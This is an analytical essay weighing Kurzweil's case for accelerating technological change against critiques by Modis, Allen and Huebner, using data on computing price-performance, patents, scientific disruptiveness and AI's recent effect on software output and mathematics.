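Kurzweil answered Modis in a comment that the publisher printed with Modis's 2012 chapter. He accused Modis of borrowing the S-curves from his book and using them against a claim he had never made, that every exponential continues forever. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns does not cover GDP, population, AIDS or car accidents, because they are not information technologies. He also argued that the number of Internet users has to level off because the number of people is limited, and that the transistor count belongs to a single paradigm. He considered calculations per second per constant dollar the basic measure and said it was still accelerating. He added that computing had already improved trillions of times over and had trillions of times still to go.

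Kurzweil's distinction between a paradigm and price-performance is fair, and Modis's evidence on transistors does not address it. He is less convincing on GDP and Internet use, because he had charted both in his book. He also dismissed the envelope curve as irrelevant without explaining why the series of paradigms should not slow down.

Modis did have a point about the claimed acceleration. In 2006 he argued that Kurzweil saw a double exponential only because he divided rising performance by falling cost, each of which follows a logistic curve. Such a ratio can just as easily grow more slowly than an exponential, and Kurzweil's 2024 chart shows no double exponential.

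The two men also argue about different thresholds. Modis wants to rule out runaway growth. But in his 2006 answer to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past although nothing there is infinite. An S-curve would be enough for Kurzweil's argument if its ceiling were high enough. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, made this point in another comment on the chapter. He thinks the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will reach that level.

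### Paul Allen's objection

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves focused on the software problem in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress.

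In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read his 2005 book. Allen had remarked that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that this is true of a single paradigm but not of the longer trend (*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011), and he gave Modis the same answer a year later.

In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil also gave figures for progress in software. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

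Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware is not enough, but events since then have weakened their argument about the brain. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is closer to building from scratch than to copying the brain, and it did not require a detailed theory of the brain. Kurzweil, too, had expected much more of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain.

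### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Modis: Internet use levels off at 72% of the US population | More than 90% |
| Modis: Internet use outside the US and EU levels off at 33% | About 70% in 2025 |
| Modis: transistors per chip rise less than eightfold from about 2012 | Elevenfold by 2022 |
| Modis: US GDP grows more slowly from 2013 | 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, up from 1.8% in 2000–2013 |
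| Kurzweil: computing per dollar doubles every year | Every sixteen months in 2005–2023 |

Modis's Internet forecast failed badly. He expected about a decade of slow growth before more growth outside the rich countries. Instead, the number of users rose from about 1 billion in 2005 to 2 billion in 2010 and 3 billion in 2015. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the world. Smartphones brought in people who had never owned a computer, much as Kurzweil's succession of paradigms would suggest.

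The transistor comparison uses Nvidia's largest single-piece chips, which had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022. Modis's series covered Intel processors, so the match is not exact. The count passed his limit, but it doubled about every three years instead of every two, so he was right that the pace would slow. Similarly, US growth since 2013 has been faster than in the years just before but slower than the average of about 3.5 percent between 1950 and 2000.

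Kurzweil's price-performance forecast came closer than these, though growth fell short of it. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to succeed flat silicon, but it has not appeared on schedule, and AI processors are still silicon integrated circuits. Much of the recent gain has come from specialized designs and stacking memory chips.

The price-performance of computing has also exceeded the limit Modis set in 2011, when he allowed growth by a factor of 10 for any trend approaching its knee. At the average rate of improvement since 2005, a dollar bought about 500 times more computing in 2023 than in 2011.

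### Cheaper computing and more spending

Much of the recent boom in AI computing comes from increased spending, so it supports Kurzweil less strongly than it appears to. The amount of computing buyers get equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing they get per dollar, and only the second factor is price-performance.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, have measured both. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023.

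Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had fallen 13-fold a year, six times faster than the cost of computing. If "six times" compares continuous rates of decline, the only reading that also fits their figure for electricity, computing per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year and doubles roughly every 19 months. Spending would then have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to account for the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so by this rough estimate higher spending explains about half of that growth.

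Spending dominates at individual companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Modis's S-curve argument fully applies to this spending, even though it does not look like the saturated demand he describes, because world economic output sets a known ceiling. If it kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic's spending would exceed that ceiling within six years.

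The rate of growth also depends on what is measured. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Calculations per second, the measure Kurzweil regards as basic, therefore miss part of the improvement. The 13-fold fall in the cost of a test score also includes better software, so it supports Kurzweil's reply to Allen more than his hardware curve.

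Progress has accelerated in one recent series. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for how badly 13 of its models predicted unseen text after their initial training. On a logarithmic scale, this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Less than a year of faster progress cannot establish a new long-term rate. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then caught up by applying two years of research at once. Those two years would resemble the slow periods Modis expects between S-curves. But progress in AI as a whole need not slow when one stage of training does. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this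 measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

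## Huebner's claim that innovation is declining

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Jonathan Huebner (2005) dated the turning point in innovation to 1873, much earlier than Modis, who in 2002 had placed the peak of change around 1990. Huebner concluded that people had already developed most of the technology that would ever be worth developing. He worked on navigation systems at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, and did the study on his own, without funding.

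### Counting events per person

Huebner reasoned that if technology has no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, so the average person should become ever more inventive. If there is a limit, inventiveness per person should rise and then fall as opportunities run out. He meant an economic limit. For example, a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody could afford to dig it.

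To see which pattern history followed, Huebner calculated his rate of innovation from the 7,198 entries dated 1453 or later in *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans.

Huebner began with an ordinary bell curve and adjusted it for population growth. He assumed that a larger population uses up the opportunities faster, which makes the bell higher and narrower:

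r = k₁ × P^k₂ × e^(−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, and t is the calendar year. The best fit to the yearly data had k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The bell is centred on 1832, but population growth delays the peak until 1873.

For 2004, with 6.4 billion people, P^k₂ is 1.77. The part of the formula before the exponential gives 26.8, and the exponential cuts this by four-fifths, to 5.4. The same calculation gives the rates for the other years, and multiplying each rate by population gives the total for the year.

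| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.32 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 23 |

(The population for 2024 is roughly what forecasters expected when Huebner wrote. The actual figure of 8.1 billion lowers the rate to 2.8.)

On Huebner's curve, the yearly total of innovations kept rising for a century after 1873, and in 2004 it was still about 60 percent higher than in 1873. He acknowledged that the twentieth century had produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but claimed that population had grown even faster. The 1873 peak in innovations per person comes from the fitted curve, while the highest ten-year average in the data falls in the 1840s.

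Huebner took the falling rate per person to mean that inventing has become harder. The rate could also have fallen because population grew fastest in places that contribute few entries to such lists. Suppose that the industrial countries had 500 million people in 1900 and a billion in 2000, and produced all the world's innovations at a constant 40 per billion inhabitants. The world rate would have fallen from 12.5 to 6.6 per billion people, even though the rate in those countries had stayed the same.

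Huebner considered dividing by population a cautious choice. World income per head grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.8-fold, so dividing by income would have made the decline steeper. However, income is a poor denominator because innovation is a major cause of rising incomes, so the measured rate of innovation would be lower the more innovation enriched people.

### Where the limit comes from

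Huebner added up the events that his formula predicts over all time and called the total the economic limit of technology. By his estimate, the world had reached 85 percent of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. If the 7,198 events he counted make up the 85 percent, the limit is about 8,500 events, which leaves about 1,300 for the future.

The data do not establish that limit. Fitting a bell curve always produces a limit, because the area under the curve is finite. A falling rate per person does not imply a limit. If the yearly total stayed at 34 forever while population grew, the rate per person would keep falling, but innovations would accumulate without limit.

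Huebner also fitted an exponential to the level of technology up to 1873 and extended it to show how far the limited curve had fallen behind. In 2004 the exponential is at 90 percent of the supposed limit, and the limited curve is at 85 percent. By the standard Modis used for his S-curves, that gap is too small to tell the two apart. But the exponential does not support Kurzweil's claim that the pace of innovation doubles every decade, because it doubles only once a century.

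### The dark age that he did not predict

The rate given by the formula falls below three events per billion people in 2024, and Huebner noted that three was the highest rate in the Dark Ages. Adler (2005) opened *Entering a dark age of innovation*, the *New Scientist* article that made the study widely known, by announcing that "we are fast approaching a new dark age". The Kurzweil Library's summary of the article, published under the same title (2005), attributed the prediction to Huebner and omitted his denial.

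Huebner told Adler, "I'm certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur in 2024". He pointed out that a far larger population would still produce far more innovations. At three events per billion people a year, a medieval world of about 300 million would have produced roughly one event a year, compared with 23 on his curve for 2024. He does ask in his paper whether technology might one day peak and then decline as it did in the Dark Ages, but only in a list of questions for the reader.

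### What a list of events can measure

Kurzweil dismissed the study because it relied on "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events", which he said had no basis as a measure of innovation. But the peak also appears in other data. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. To address the bias towards recent events, Murray stopped at 1950 and used only reference works written later. According to the essay *Scientific stagnation*, he also found that science was most productive per head in the late 1800s.

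Kurzweil's objection is stronger for recent decades. Between 1960 and 2000 the total on Huebner's curve stays between 36 and 41 events a year, while world population doubles. Population growth therefore accounts for almost all of the fall in the per-capita rate. Authors who gave each recent decade about the same number of pages would produce this result regardless of how much was invented. But the objection also weakens Kurzweil's own milestone charts, which are based on much shorter lists.

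Eric Drexler, who developed some of the founding ideas of nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He said that some had grown exponentially and others had not. This method is better for any single technology, and it explains how both sides could find support, since computing has become vastly cheaper while airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. It does not produce an overall rate, because that requires deciding how much a faster chip counts against a faster aircraft. Drexler also expected nanotechnology to break through Huebner's limit by letting people manufacture goods atom by atom on a desktop, but two decades later no such machine exists.

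John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but thought that innovation was becoming less visible. Much of the progress in a modern car lies in the computing used in its design, supply chain and assembly, and none of this appears as an invention in a chronology. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's comparison of a Model T with a Toyota Prius, which have very different technologies under the hood.

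Huebner answered that it made no difference whether people or machines did the innovating. If chroniclers of technology did not notice something, he told Adler, "it is probably a minor event". The chronology used in his own paper gives a reason to doubt this, because it has 37 entries about space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003. Huebner mentions them to show that the recent count is, if anything, too high, since most of the flights repeated existing technology. But they also show that chroniclers notice spectacular events more readily than improvements inside a factory or a chip.

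Modis took a middle position. He agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last, but expected a long, slow decline that mirrored the rise. He thought the world was about halfway along the curve, while Huebner put it at 85 percent. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) describes Huebner's claim as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations, which is a more careful reading than a fall in human inventiveness.

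### Patents and innovations by country

Huebner knew that most of the world's population growth had been in poor countries, so he checked his result against US patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Bailey, it had dropped by half by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. Smart added newer figures and found that it had returned to 95 percent of the peak.

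The patent rate continued to recover. US residents received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or roughly 510 per million people, whereas Huebner's ten-year averages never reached 400. The rate has slipped since then, but a bell curve that peaked in 1916 cannot have a higher peak a century later. This invalidates his supporting evidence but does not prove that Americans have become more inventive, because changes in patent law and company strategy also affect how many patents people seek and obtain.

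A much larger list of innovations now allows a more direct test of Huebner's claim. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 technological innovations, up to 1999, from English Wikipedia. They found that innovations per head had risen steadily in the United States for two centuries, had stagnated in Britain since its industrial heyday, and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people accounted for half of all innovations.

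This contradicts the idea that inventing became harder everywhere after 1873, and it suggests that world population is a poor denominator. The list has its own bias, since Wikipedia's editors probably write more about recent inventions than forgotten ones, which would exaggerate the American rise. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patents across countries, but only for the last decades of the twentieth century.

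### Ideas that take more work

Economists have better evidence for the part of Huebner's argument that does not depend on a limit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Shkliarevsky summarizes their results in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (2022). Research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep income per head growing at a constant rate. Sustaining Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

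Research productivity falls even when researchers achieve as much as before in absolute terms. If a team adds one unit a year to a technology, growth is 2 percent when the technology stands at 50 units but 1 percent when it stands at 100, so the team's research productivity has halved. Falling research productivity therefore means that sustaining exponential growth takes increasing research effort, which is a weaker claim than Huebner's that innovation is declining.

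The equations in Kurzweil's 2005 book predict ever faster growth in computing if the resources devoted to it also grow exponentially. The number of researchers grew enormously, but transistor counts kept doubling at roughly the same pace, so some of the extra effort must have gone into overcoming difficulties that his equations leave out.

The writer Alexey Guzey disputes the wider conclusion. He argues that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, is an unreliable measure of innovation, and that a few selected industries cannot represent all research. These objections weaken the economy-wide figure more than the one for Moore's law, where the output is well defined.

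Falling research productivity does not necessarily mean that ideas are running out. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, compared the texts of more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023 and found that inventions have become less alike. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a telephone patent on the same day. Such overlaps were common at the time, but as a share of patents they have since fallen by more than 98 percent. In the economists' model, inventors who work further apart produce more valuable inventions but learn less from one another. The economists attribute about 40 percent of the decline in research productivity to this growing distance between inventors.

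Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people had already found, leaving only twigs and leaves. Ganguli and colleagues describe something closer to an expanding field in which inventors work further and further apart. But their 40 percent figure depends on the model and the measure of similarity. An older method of comparing texts, applied to the same patents, shows inventions becoming more alike.

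### Disruptive papers and patents

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. A disruptive paper, in their sense, leads later researchers to cite it instead of the work it built on. They measured this with the CD index:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1.

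Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a weakness in this measure. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original histograms, although the main analysis included them. Without them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked a sample of papers listed as having no references and found that 93 percent did have some. They concluded that the curves mainly reflect improvements in the databases.

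Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of this problem came from the critics' own database, which contained millions of editorials, obituaries and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Nearly all the sampled papers that also appeared in the original study's database had their references recorded correctly. After removing every work without references from the critics' data, Park and colleagues still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Holst and colleagues were right that works without references had a large effect on the original charts, but the reply gives good reason to think some decline remains.

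*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write it, so it is not a neutral review, but some of the studies don't use citations and instead compare products, images or the wording of patents. The exceptions include AI research, which one study found more disruptive after 2014.

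A study of 41 million papers found that the share that were disruptive fell from nearly half in 1965 to less than a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. Huebner's data also show a falling average without a collapse in the total. But because many more scientists were working in 2020, a steady total is far from the accelerating pace that Kurzweil describes. None of these figures can be used to test whether the rate of innovation peaked in 1873, because the main series begin in the twentieth century.

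### Whether AI can reverse the decline

Huebner offered a second explanation for his curve, that people were approaching the limits of the human brain instead of the limits of technology. In that case, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate of innovation again. His forecast therefore depends on which explanation is right, since machines could relieve a shortage of brainpower but not a shortage of worthwhile inventions.

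Software is the field where AI has had the most time to show an effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180 percent more code changes but worked on only 50 percent more projects and issued only 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

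The likely cause is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI supplies and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. At that elasticity, if the two count equally and human effort stays fixed, 180 percent more code raises the next stage's output by 24 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and better tools may take over more of the reviewing. For now, though, counting code changes would greatly overstate how much more software people receive.

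Mathematics has fewer such bottlenecks, because a computer can check a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture, so the result favours Huebner's second explanation, at least in mathematics. In a count like his, the proof would be one event, with the same weight as another space shuttle flight.
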